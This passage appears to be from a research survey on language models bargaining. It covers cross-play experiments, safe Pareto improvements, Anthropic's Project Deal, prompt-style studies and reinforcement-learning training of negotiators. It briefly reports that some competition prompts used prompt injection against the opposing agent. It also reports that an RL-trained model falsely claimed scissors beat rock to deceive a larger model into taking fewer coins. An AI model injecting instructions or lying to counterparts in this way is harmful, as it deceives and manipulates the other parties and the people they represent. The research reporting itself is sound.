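No known study repeats the 2021 experiment with larger models, but several studies from 2026 have different language models negotiate with each other. *PieArena* (2026) has each model negotiate 20 times with a copy of itself, and six times in each of the two roles with every other model. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) pairs Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in 720 games, varying how compatible their goals are and whether they keep the same partner. *SidConArena* (2026) also uses same-model games and mixed-model tournaments.

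These designs can show whether models do worse with unfamiliar partners, but they can't isolate normative disagreement, because nobody trained the models to favor known, different splits. The models have also learned from similar text, which may give them similar expectations. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that language models reached agreement easily, but Claude and GPT-5.4 both reached efficient and fair deals only about 8% of the time. A closer replication would train copies of one large model to bargain using different welfare functions, then test every pairing in both roles.

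*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a related failure in a tournament. A reinforcement-learned policy that had trained only in isolated negotiations made far fewer deals when rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. Evidently, unfamiliar competitors can cause trouble as well as unfamiliar partners. Training against rivals prevented this collapse, but that version failed because some of its inputs had different values in the tournament than in training, a mismatch unrelated to bargaining.

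### Making a clash less harmful

Another approach is to limit the damage when demands clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in unpublished work in 2016. An agent would adopt a harmless extra goal and care about it as much as its real goals, in the hope that others would threaten the extra goal instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, developed a more general idea, the *safe Pareto improvement*. This is a change to a game that leaves no side worse off than in the original, however their representatives would have played it.

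In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it or yield. Each representative can also choose whether to send an army. If both send armies, the payoffs are:

| | B demands | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without armies the payoffs are the same, except that each side gets 1 if both demand the desert. But an unarmed country facing an armed one loses 5, and the armed country gains 5. Sending an army is therefore better for each country, whatever the other does.

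The countries can instead order their representatives to send no army but to choose as if competing demands still gave each side −3. The representatives face the same decision as before, so they should make the same choices. If both demand the desert, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3, and the other payoffs stay the same.

Suppose each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's only symmetric equilibrium. Under the original rules, each country averages 0.75. The demands clash in one encounter out of sixteen, and removing the damage from these clashes raises the average to 1. The countries can tell that the change can't hurt them even without knowing these probabilities.

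The argument requires each country's order to be binding and to apply only if the other country gives the same order. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed opponent. The representatives must also ignore options that are always worse, and make the same choices in games that differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that the sides can verify afterwards.

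A calculating bargainer would plausibly meet the last condition, but a trained network might not. It may have learned how to respond to one description of a game and respond differently to another. The developers could avoid this by letting the agents play the original game and replacing only the final outcome of a clash. The agents would then have to keep acting as though the original damage were real.

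### Keeping demands unchanged

Safe Pareto improvements could encourage agents to demand more. Suppose A and B can each ask for 6 or 4 of 10 units, and get nothing if both ask for 6. In the symmetric equilibrium, each asks for 6 a third of the time and averages 4 units. Both ask for 6 in one encounter out of nine. If their developers arrange for each to get 3 units in those encounters, and the agents ask for 6 as often as before, the average rises to 4.33.

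But if the agents learn that a clash now gives each of them 3 units, asking for 6 becomes more attractive. In the new symmetric equilibrium, they ask for 6 two thirds of the time and clash in four encounters out of nine. Each agent's average falls back to 4, so the whole benefit disappears. To prevent this, the developers would have to keep the 3 units out of the training reward. Even then, the developers might prefer more aggressive agents because clashes would do less harm.

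*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a stricter kind of improvement that avoids this incentive. The players choose between meaningless tokens and commit in advance to the outcome of each combination. Each player's real payoffs must be a linear rescaling of its payoffs in the original game. This preserves the game's strategic structure, so a clash remains just as bad relative to the other outcomes.

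Payments between the players can't produce a safe improvement in the following game of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. They lose 9 each if both dare and get 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The two outcomes in which only one player dares already have the greatest possible total, 6, so neither player's payoff in them can rise without the other's falling. A linear rescaling of the payoffs that leaves both 5 and 1 unchanged also leaves −9 unchanged, so the players still lose 9 each if both dare.

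Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an investor. If both players choose the token for daring, they commit to an outcome with a total payoff of 6 instead of −18, and pay the investor the difference of 24. Each player then still ends up with −9, not counting the investor's advance payment. If the investor expects each player to dare a sixth of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth 2/3. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5.33 to 6. They receive this money whatever happens, so it gives them no reason to dare more often. The scheme requires that the investor can't influence how the players act, that the players make no other commitments before the sale, and that the price doesn't change what they expect of each other.

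Agents that can read each other's code could also use the programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), which work out what their usual strategies would lead to and then renegotiate if the result is inefficient. This aims to guarantee each side at least its least-preferred efficient outcome, which would be 2 for A and 1 for B in the asymmetric concert game. The paper argues that each side would choose such a program on its own, under certain assumptions about how the other would respond, but one of its authors has since called a step in that argument questionable. The guarantee is valuable when a clash is worse than giving the other side everything. It doesn't help if two agents are dividing 10 units and any split is possible, because each side's least-preferred efficient outcome is then zero, the same as an impasse.

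The parties must also agree on which improvement to use, and they may prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made safe improvements available much more often, but also tended to make it harder to bargain over which one to use.

More generally, Torges argues that agents that disagree about a split may also disagree about the principle or procedure for resolving it. He thinks developers are in a better position to agree before deployment, because they don't yet know which arrangement will favour their own system. They could coordinate on the rewards and training environments that shape how their agents bargain. This argument is weaker if a developer can run cross-play tests first, since those tests could show which welfare function would give its agent the larger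 share.

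## How language models divide a surplus without training for it

Most language models were not rewarded in training for winning a larger share, so their demands come from the text they learned from, preference training and prompts. A model may be able to work out the equilibrium of a bargaining game and still play differently.

### Solving a game and playing it

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, tested whether five models could find the solution given by theory when told to be rational and self-interested. The models played ultimatum games, alternating-offers games, and games in which one side decides what information to pass to the other. Some versions stated the problem mathematically, while others described splitting coins or making a deal. Theory gives a solution in 62 of the settings.

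The results depended heavily on the kind of model. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer, had correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 with the theoretical solutions. The three models that answer directly had correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. A high correlation doesn't mean that a model got the right number, since one that always asked for half the predicted share would still have a correlation of 1.

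o3's payoffs are easier to interpret. In two of the longer bargaining games, the surplus was 2/3 and play could stop at random, so neither side knew which round would be the last. When the same side made every offer, it kept practically the whole surplus in every run, as theory predicts. When the sides took turns, the side whose offer succeeded got about half the surplus in 10 of 12 runs and all of it in the other two.

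Only the game with a fixed proposer can distinguish equilibrium play from fairness, because theory also predicts a nearly equal split when patient players take turns making offers. The rules prevented proposers from demanding less than half. Neither equilibrium play nor fairness explains the two exceptions, because a responder that can make the next offer shouldn't accept a share of zero. Agreement took 2.2 rounds on average, whereas in equilibrium the responder accepts the first offer.

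Models behave more like people when they aren't told to be rational. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models refused low offers in ultimatum games unless the prompt told them to maximize their own payoff, although this varied by model and wording. The large offers that GPT-4o and Claude made in the coin game described earlier fit this pattern.

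Models also respond too little to patience. When Liang and Xu swapped the two sides' discount factors, the split moved less than half as far as theory predicts. Their models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than o3 and could presumably solve Rubinstein's game if asked. But a supply contract is harder to recognize as Rubinstein's game than a puzzle about coins is, so the models may not have worked out the game's solution.

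### A house with $10,000 to divide

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller was asking $240,000 but would take as little as $225,000, and the buyer could pay up to $235,000, so the surplus was $10,000. Each side knew only its own limit. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The researchers compared the results with existing data from people who had bargained over the same house.

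If both limits were known, Nash's formula and equal division would give the same price, $230,000. That was also the median price among people, so their result doesn't distinguish strategic bargaining from fairness. The models' results are more informative because they fit neither explanation. The median was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Restricting the models to numerical offers without conversation changed these medians by at most $500.

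At $225,000 the seller gains nothing, like a responder in the ultimatum game's subgame-perfect equilibrium. But these sellers could have made a counteroffer, and the buyer would have gained from any price below $235,000.

Shah and colleagues report that the models' buyers anchored at $225,000 and that sellers often revealed their limit early, against their instructions. A buyer that knows the seller's limit has little reason to offer more. The figures for anchors need some care, though. The paper describes an anchor as a side's initial offer but calculates it by fitting a curve to all of that side's offers,

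$$y(x) = d + b\tanh(ax - c),$$

where $x$ is the turn, $y$ is the offer and $d$ is the anchor. The number $d$ is the midpoint between the two levels that the curve approaches, which needn't be where the offers began. Among people who negotiated in words, the buyers' anchor was $230,500 and the sellers' was $229,500. If these had been opening offers, the typical buyer would have started above the typical seller, and there would have been nothing to discuss for more than five turns.

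Shah and colleagues then changed how much leverage each side had. A strong seller was in no hurry and had other interested buyers, while a weak seller wanted to sell quickly in a recession. A strong buyer had similar houses to choose from, while a weak buyer had a growing family and no other leads. The price limits stayed the same. Because the prompts put no numbers on impatience, theory predicts only a direction: the price should be higher with a strong seller than with a weak one, and higher with a weak buyer than with a strong one. These are the median prices in thousands of dollars:

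| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini moved in the predicted direction, and only when the buyer's position changed. o4-mini moved in the opposite direction in both comparisons and gave a weak seller the whole surplus. The other two models didn't respond to leverage.

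The models did respond to details that should matter less. When the prompts described the house and gave the prices of similar houses nearby, GPT-4.1-mini settled between $230,000 and $233,800, close to the $233,600 that a slightly larger house had sold for. Without those details, it settled at $225,000 in every scenario. But it also settled at $225,000 in the original negotiations, which included comparable sales, so it is hard to tell which part of the wording raised the price.

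Four small models from one company are too little evidence for the paper's broad conclusion that better models don't negotiate better. The four are also well behind the models of 2026. In Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, for example, newer models responded strongly to which side could make the last offer.

### Generosity between copies

A model may also divide things in half out of habit, without looking for a better trade. Albayaydh and Zhao tested this with two resources of 100 units each. One agent got 2 points per unit of the first resource and 1 point per unit of the second, and the other agent's values were the reverse. Both agents get 200 points if each takes all of the resource it values more, but only 150 if they split both resources in half.

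Because the two sides mirror each other, Nash's solution, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal gains all give the same split, though the test can distinguish it from cutting everything in half. When two Llama models negotiated freely, their agreements achieved 75% and 76% of the maximum total, about what halving would give. Any split that gives one side the same percentage of both resources also yields 75%. In one transcript, the agents agreed that one would take 60 units of the first resource and 40 of the second. With the values above, that would be worth 160 points to each, so they traded in the right direction but not far enough to reach the maximum.

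A fixed format for offers raised the larger model's efficiency to 84% but barely changed the smaller one's. Software that checked each message against the rules made the results less variable. The study is small, with 30 runs per condition, and its first measurements missed some agreements that the software didn't recognize. It doesn't report which side got more.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people and with programs built for a bargaining game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for each of the other colours. The players took turns proposing a total of nine trades.

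The exchange ratio determines how a trade divides the surplus. Suppose A and B both value a green chip at 50 cents, but A values a blue chip at 20 cents and B values it at 90 cents. If A gives B one blue chip for one green, A gains 30 cents and B gains 40 cents. If A gives two blue chips for one green, A gains 10 cents and B gains $1.30.

The researchers recruited 216 people to play, then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and *Bayesian agents* play from the same starting positions. Bayesian agents keep a probability for each combination of values the other players might have. When a player accepts or refuses a trade, these agents discard the combinations that don't fit that choice. They then propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

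In the game with three chip colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the largest possible total gain and groups of people achieved 59%. Across versions of the game, Gemini achieved 42% to 45% and the Bayesian agents 74% to 80%. GPT-4o and people traded differently despite their similar totals. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and many of their offers failed.

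Each group contained only one kind of player, so a model's generosity always benefited a copy of itself. Averaged over many games, each player should get about a third of its group's gains, whether the group trades fairly or ruthlessly. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of player's split is closer to theory, or how much GPT-4o would lose to a Bayesian agent, though GPT-4o's offers suggest it would lose a lot. Accepting offers early hurt its results even among copies, because agents often gave away chips they later needed for a better trade.

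Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations contributed to this generosity, but they didn't compare models before and after that training. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

### The model as a source of bargaining power

In theory, a side's bargaining advantage comes from its patience, its attitude to risk and its alternatives. The theory gives no role to bargaining ability, which economists before Nash believed in. An experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found something like that ability in language models.

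For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose trades people carried out.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each advantage was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. People represented by Opus also completed about two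 more deals each.

Anthropic estimates that replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the price by only 23 cents, so a person who switches to a stronger model gains mostly at the expense of trading partners who don't.

The estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect on prices if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. In a less reliable comparison from its report, Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two kinds of buyers bought different items. None of these figures shows how the surplus was split, since nobody knows exactly what each item was worth to its buyer and seller.

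The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Among 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study of retail negotiations in which model strength had a smaller effect on price. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. Secondhand goods may leave more room to haggle than retail products. The article also describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user hoped to pay $500. A model may treat a budget as a preference, whereas in theory a bargainer never goes beyond its reservation value.

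Bargaining power is different from a bias toward one role. The uneven splits between copies of Qwen3-Max in Liang and Xu's experiment can't reflect a difference in bargaining power, since the two sides were equally capable. Similarly, the house prices above don't show which of the four models would win if they bargained with each other.

Tournaments between different models can measure strength more directly. *PieArena* runs them on business-school negotiation cases, and also collected 167 sessions in which people negotiated. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026) reports on research into which of five leading models wins and why. Yale's announcement doesn't name the models or the winner, so it doesn't yet add evidence about what makes a model strong.

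### Friendly and forceful prompts

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) tested prompts on a much larger scale in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, a study that the journal PNAS published in 2026, according to MIT Sloan (2026). In their competition, 278 participants wrote prompts for AI agents, which then played 180,098 negotiations. Some negotiations were only over a price, such as that of a used chair, while others were over a rental or employment contract with several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

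GPT-4.5 scored each prompt separately for *warmth* (friendliness and sympathy) and *dominance* (assertiveness and force), so a prompt could score high on both. Across all negotiations, including those that ended in impasse, warmer agents earned more points in contract negotiations and claimed more value in price negotiations. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at contract negotiations that ended in agreement, warmer agents earned fewer points. They did better overall because they reached agreement more often.

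More dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they failed to reach one more often. Their larger shares more than made up for the lost deals in the price negotiations, but dominance gave them no significant overall advantage in the contract negotiations.

Each side in Nash's smoothed demand game faces the same trade-off between a larger share and a greater risk of getting nothing. Suppose a forceful agent reaches agreement 65% of the time and gets 6 of 10 units when it does, while a friendly agent reaches agreement 95% of the time and gets 4.5 units. The forceful agent averages 3.9 units and the friendly one about 4.3. If partners became more accommodating and the forceful agent reached agreement 75% of the time, its average would rise to 4.5, above the friendly agent's. The best prompt therefore depends on the other entrants, much as an obstinate agent's success depends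 on how many partners give way.

These results are correlational because participants chose how warm or dominant to make their prompts, and those who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. Some prompts used tactics outside bargaining theory, in which a player can influence its opponent's choices but not change its opponent's goals. One such tactic was *prompt injection*, in which one agent's message contains text meant to make the other model follow new instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that these tactics also affected performance.

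### Do prompts and opening offers explain the gaps?

Differences between models may well come from differences in what people tell them. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated with each other, which suggests that differences between prompt writers affect the negotiation and that prompts may amplify them.

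The house negotiations are another example. Shah and colleagues print several of the prompts for the leverage scenarios, and these give the buyer a target price of $225,000, which is also the lowest price the seller may accept. Neither the buyer's prompt nor the seller's mentions the midpoint of $230,000. A buyer that keeps offering $225,000 may be following its instructions, and a seller that agrees is still within its own.

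Opening offers could explain part of Opus's advantage. In one Project Deal negotiation, the seller's agent suggested $75 for a broken folding bike, the buyer's offered $55, and they agreed on $65, halfway between. If agents usually meet in the middle, opening $10 higher raises the price by $5. People who asked their agents to negotiate aggressively sold their items for roughly $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on what sellers received. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay significantly less either.

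Prompts can't explain the gap between Opus and Haiku, because each person's interview produced the instructions for all four markets, and the model that carried them out in the mixed markets was chosen at random. The evidence that aggressive instructions don't help is weaker, because participants chose their own style and a sample of 69 could easily be too small to reveal a modest effect.

The effect of prompts on house prices also depends on the model. Under the same strong-seller prompts, the median price was $225,000 with GPT-4o-mini and $235,000 with GPT-4.1-nano, a difference that moved the entire surplus from the buyer to the seller. Qian and colleagues also tried a more elaborate prompting method, in which a model generated several proposals and then chose one, but it did little to improve either model's results.

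Opening offers are harder to rule out as an explanation. The anchors in the original house negotiations don't predict the prices well. If the agents had met halfway between the anchors, GPT-4.1-mini would have settled at $226,500 and GPT-4.1-nano at $226,250. Their actual medians were $225,000 for mini and $228,500 for nano, and nano's was higher than either side's anchor. Since the anchors aren't really first offers, this is only weak evidence against the explanation. A better test would fix both sides' first offers and change only the model that continues the negotiation.

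Even if that test removed most of the gap, a good opening could be part of what makes a model strong. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Having several interested buyers also gives a seller better alternatives to any single deal, which does count as a source of power in bargaining theory. Those alternatives are assumed in the theory, but an agent in an open market has to find them, and a stronger model may be better at that too.

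## Language models trained by reinforcement to bargain

A developer can train a model to win a larger share by rewarding it for the deals it makes. This idea predates today's large models. Bergemann and colleagues cite Lewis and colleagues (2017), whose models learned to negotiate in ordinary language over the items in Deal or No Deal.

### From a reward to a demand

The usual method is now *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model negotiates the same deal several times, and because it chooses its words partly at random, the results differ. Training then makes the words from the better-paid negotiations more likely and the words from the worse-paid ones less likely. The size of the change depends on each negotiation's *advantage*,

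$$\hat A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $R_g$ is the reward from negotiation $g$, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose a buyer can pay up to $100 for an item that costs the seller $60, and its reward is its share of the $40 surplus. In four attempts, it pays $90, $80 and $70, and the fourth ends without a deal. The rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, so the advantages are −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 and −1.34. The deal at $90 left the buyer $10 better off, but training makes that behaviour less likely because the four attempts earned more on average. The buyer gradually learns to demand more if some of its attempts do so by chance.

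Every word the model produced in a negotiation gets the same credit, whether or not it affected the price. To keep the model from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty based on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

### Training against a fixed counterpart

A model that bargains against a counterpart that doesn't learn is trained toward the best reply to that counterpart's strategy. Suppose a fixed seller accepts any first offer that gives it at least 3 of 10 units. The buyer learns to open by offering 3 and is never refused, so an old habit of raising its offer after a refusal can survive. The seller could then do better by refusing once, so the pair isn't in equilibrium, even though the buyer has found the best reply.

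Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters against a fixed copy of the same model as the seller. They bargained over products from Amazon, and each side knew only its own limit. Software stopped the seller from going below its cost. If $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the agreed price, the buyer's reward was

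$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}.$$

The buyer got 0 for no deal and −1 for offering more than its budget or breaking the required format.

Before training, the buyer usually opened close to its budget. Its opening offers fell sharply during the first 12 updates. Between updates 12 and 20, they were so low that sellers often walked away, and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered. After update 30, it began opening lower again, but negotiations were longer and about 90% of them still ended in a deal.

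One product was a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 as soon as the seller asked for $60, which left the buyer no surplus. The trained buyer offered $10, $25 and then $30, which the seller accepted, so the buyer got 79% of the surplus.

On 128 products held back from training, the trained buyer reached agreement 92% of the time and averaged 84% of the surplus in those deals. Before training, it had reached agreement 73% of the time and averaged 24%. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, agreed as often as the trained buyer but averaged 44%. Liu and colleagues also tested the buyers against sellers that the trained buyer had never met. These are the average rewards, including negotiations that failed:

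| Seller | Trained buyer | Same buyer before training | GPT-5.4 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.18 |
| Training seller, told to beg | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Training seller, told to insult | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Training seller, told not to yield | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

The trained buyer kept its lead with every seller, but against GPT-5.4 its reward fell by nearly half and only 75% of negotiations ended in a deal.

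Liu and colleagues attribute the late improvement to persuasion. The longer conversations are consistent with this, but the buyer may instead have learned which sequence of offers this seller would accept. Training a second buyer that could send only numbers would distinguish between the two explanations.

The rules also favoured the buyer. It spoke first in each of up to six rounds, so it could make the last offer that the other side could accept, and delay carried no penalty. If the buyer had known the seller's cost, backward induction would predict that it gets the entire surplus. The trained buyer's 84% is closer to that prediction than GPT-5.4's 44%, although the exact prediction differs when the cost is private.

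### Imitation and reinforcement pulling apart

Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. The models then trained with GRPO against a fixed GPT-4.1, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller.

Imitation training roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in completed deals, but in most cases it made deals less frequent. Reinforcement learning reversed both effects. Against GPT-4.1, the larger model as a seller reached a deal in 97.3% of negotiations before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement. The smaller model's share of the surplus as a buyer was 22.4% before training, 40.8% after imitation and 20.4% after reinforcement. Results were similar against o3-mini, which the models had not trained with.

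Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave nothing for walking away and so pushed the models to close deals. This explanation fits the larger seller's results. After imitation, sellers got at most about 68% of the surplus in completed deals. The larger seller reached agreement in only 49.3% of negotiations, so it averaged at most 34% of the surplus overall. After reinforcement, it got 40.2% in almost every negotiation.

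The explanation doesn't work for the smaller buyer. After imitation, it reached agreement 69.8% of the time, so it averaged about 28% of the surplus across all negotiations. After reinforcement, it got 20.4% of the surplus in completed deals and couldn't have matched that average even by closing every deal. Reinforcement therefore lowered the part of the reward that measured bargaining success. This may be because the other parts, for well-formed messages and consistent offers, were worth up to 1.5 points, while the surplus share was worth at most 1.

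### Does a larger model learn more?

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models of four sizes as sellers, using the same GRPO recipe for each. The seller and buyer negotiated contracts with 7 to 10 terms, and each knew only its own priorities. A seller scored from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and −0.3 for no deal. The sellers trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini and were tested against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

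| Parameters (billions) | Before training | After 104 steps | After 56 steps at triple the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the lower learning rate, larger models gained more, and the smallest gained almost nothing. Tripling the rate helped the two smallest models most, so part of the apparent effect of size came from a poor choice of learning rate. Tabacof and Joglekar don't claim a general law, because they trained each model only once at each rate and the two smallest have a different architecture. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 as a seller and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504. The 12-billion-parameter model beat both after training, but it had already scored slightly above them before.

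A seller can gain either by finding trades that help both sides or by taking more from the buyer. At the lower learning rate, the largest model gained 0.078 as the seller while the buyers lost 0.072, so most of its gain was a transfer from them. At the higher rate, the buyers lost only about half as much as the seller gained, so the two sides' combined utility rose.

The largest model also named specific terms in its first message more often, in 26% of negotiations before training and almost all of them after training at the higher rate. Those opening terms would have been worth 0.757 to the seller on average, and the final deals were worth 0.135 less. A demanding opening may have helped, but it can't fully explain the gains, because the 4.5-billion model gained the most at the higher rate and named terms in its first message in only 21% of negotiations.

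### When asking for everything always pays

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained both sides at once, in games where two agents divide items over ten rounds. In each round, both say at the same time how many items they want. If there are $q$ items and the agents ask for $p_A$ and $p_B$, A gets

$$\frac{q\,p_A}{\max(q,\;p_A+p_B)}.$$

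If the demands fit within the total, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, the rule divides the items in proportion to the demands. With 10 coins, two demands of 10 give each agent 5. Demands of 5 and 10 give 3.33 and 6.67, so the agent that asked for half gets less than if it had also asked for all 10.

The Nash demand game would give both sides nothing in each of these cases. If B asks for 6 in that game, A does best by asking for 4. Under the proportional rule, A gets 4 by asking for 4 but 6.25 by asking for 10. Asking for more never lowers an agent's payoff within a round, whatever the other agent does. Piche and colleagues used the rule because it gives the agents a payoff to learn from in every round. But it removes the possibility of impasse, so their results don't show how often trained agents would fail to agree.

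Greed is still wasteful in these games because some items go to the agent that values them less. In *Split No-Comm*, two agents divide three kinds of items without exchanging messages. An item of each kind is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both agents see all the values. The agents always value some items differently. If both ask for everything, each averages 82.5 points per round. Each would average 127.5 if each took the items it valued more and they split the rest equally.

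In *Trust-and-Split*, two agents split 10 coins each round. Piche and colleagues used only one kind of item partly because Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had found that models with up to 70 billion parameters struggled to follow instructions when they bargained over several kinds of items for several rounds. Each agent privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange one message each, then make their demands, and see each other's hands and demands before the next round. If both demand all 10 coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the agent with the winning hand takes all the coins, the average is 50, and over many rounds both agents benefit because each wins about half the time.

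Piche and colleagues first trained each agent with GRPO on its own reward, using models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In both games, every model ended up near the greedy payoff. In Split No-Comm, agents asked for as much as possible of every item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

Equilibrium theory predicts this result. In a single round, asking for everything is the best choice whatever the other side does. If the agents know which round is last, backward induction implies that they should ask for everything in every earlier round too. Training therefore removed the generosity that untrained models often show and moved them to the equilibrium.

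Nash's formula gives a different answer in Split No-Comm, where it selects the division worth 127.5 to each side on average. In Trust-and-Split, if the agents bargain over a single round, the formula divides the coins 5–5, which is also the greedy outcome, because it ignores the scale on which each side values them. If they bargain over the whole series, it gives all the coins in each round to the side with the winning hand, and both sides average 50.

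Greedy training can also produce an agent that exploits others. Piche and colleagues trained a small model in Trust-and-Split against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, which reasoned only briefly before answering. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so that it seemed to have the winning hand, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced a similar result.

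### Rewarding generosity only when a partner returns it

One remedy, which Cao and colleagues used, is a prosocial reward equal to the sum of both sides' payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. But against greedy agents, they got 17.5 while the greedy agents got 50.6.

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperated without being so easy to exploit. LOLA can produce such agents, but its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. They instead adapted *Advantage Alignment*, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for smaller networks. It assumes that partners tend to choose actions that are good for them, and it changes only how much credit an agent gets for its own actions. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the advantages of A and B from round $t$ onward, compared with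 other games that had the same hands or item values. A's credit for what it did in round $t$ is

$$c_t = a_t + \beta\gamma\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}a_k\Bigr)\,b_t.$$

The first term is the ordinary credit for A's own results. The sum in brackets measures how well A has done so far, with more weight on recent rounds because the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The second term rewards A for helping B if A has done well so far, and for hurting B if A has done badly. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this second term.

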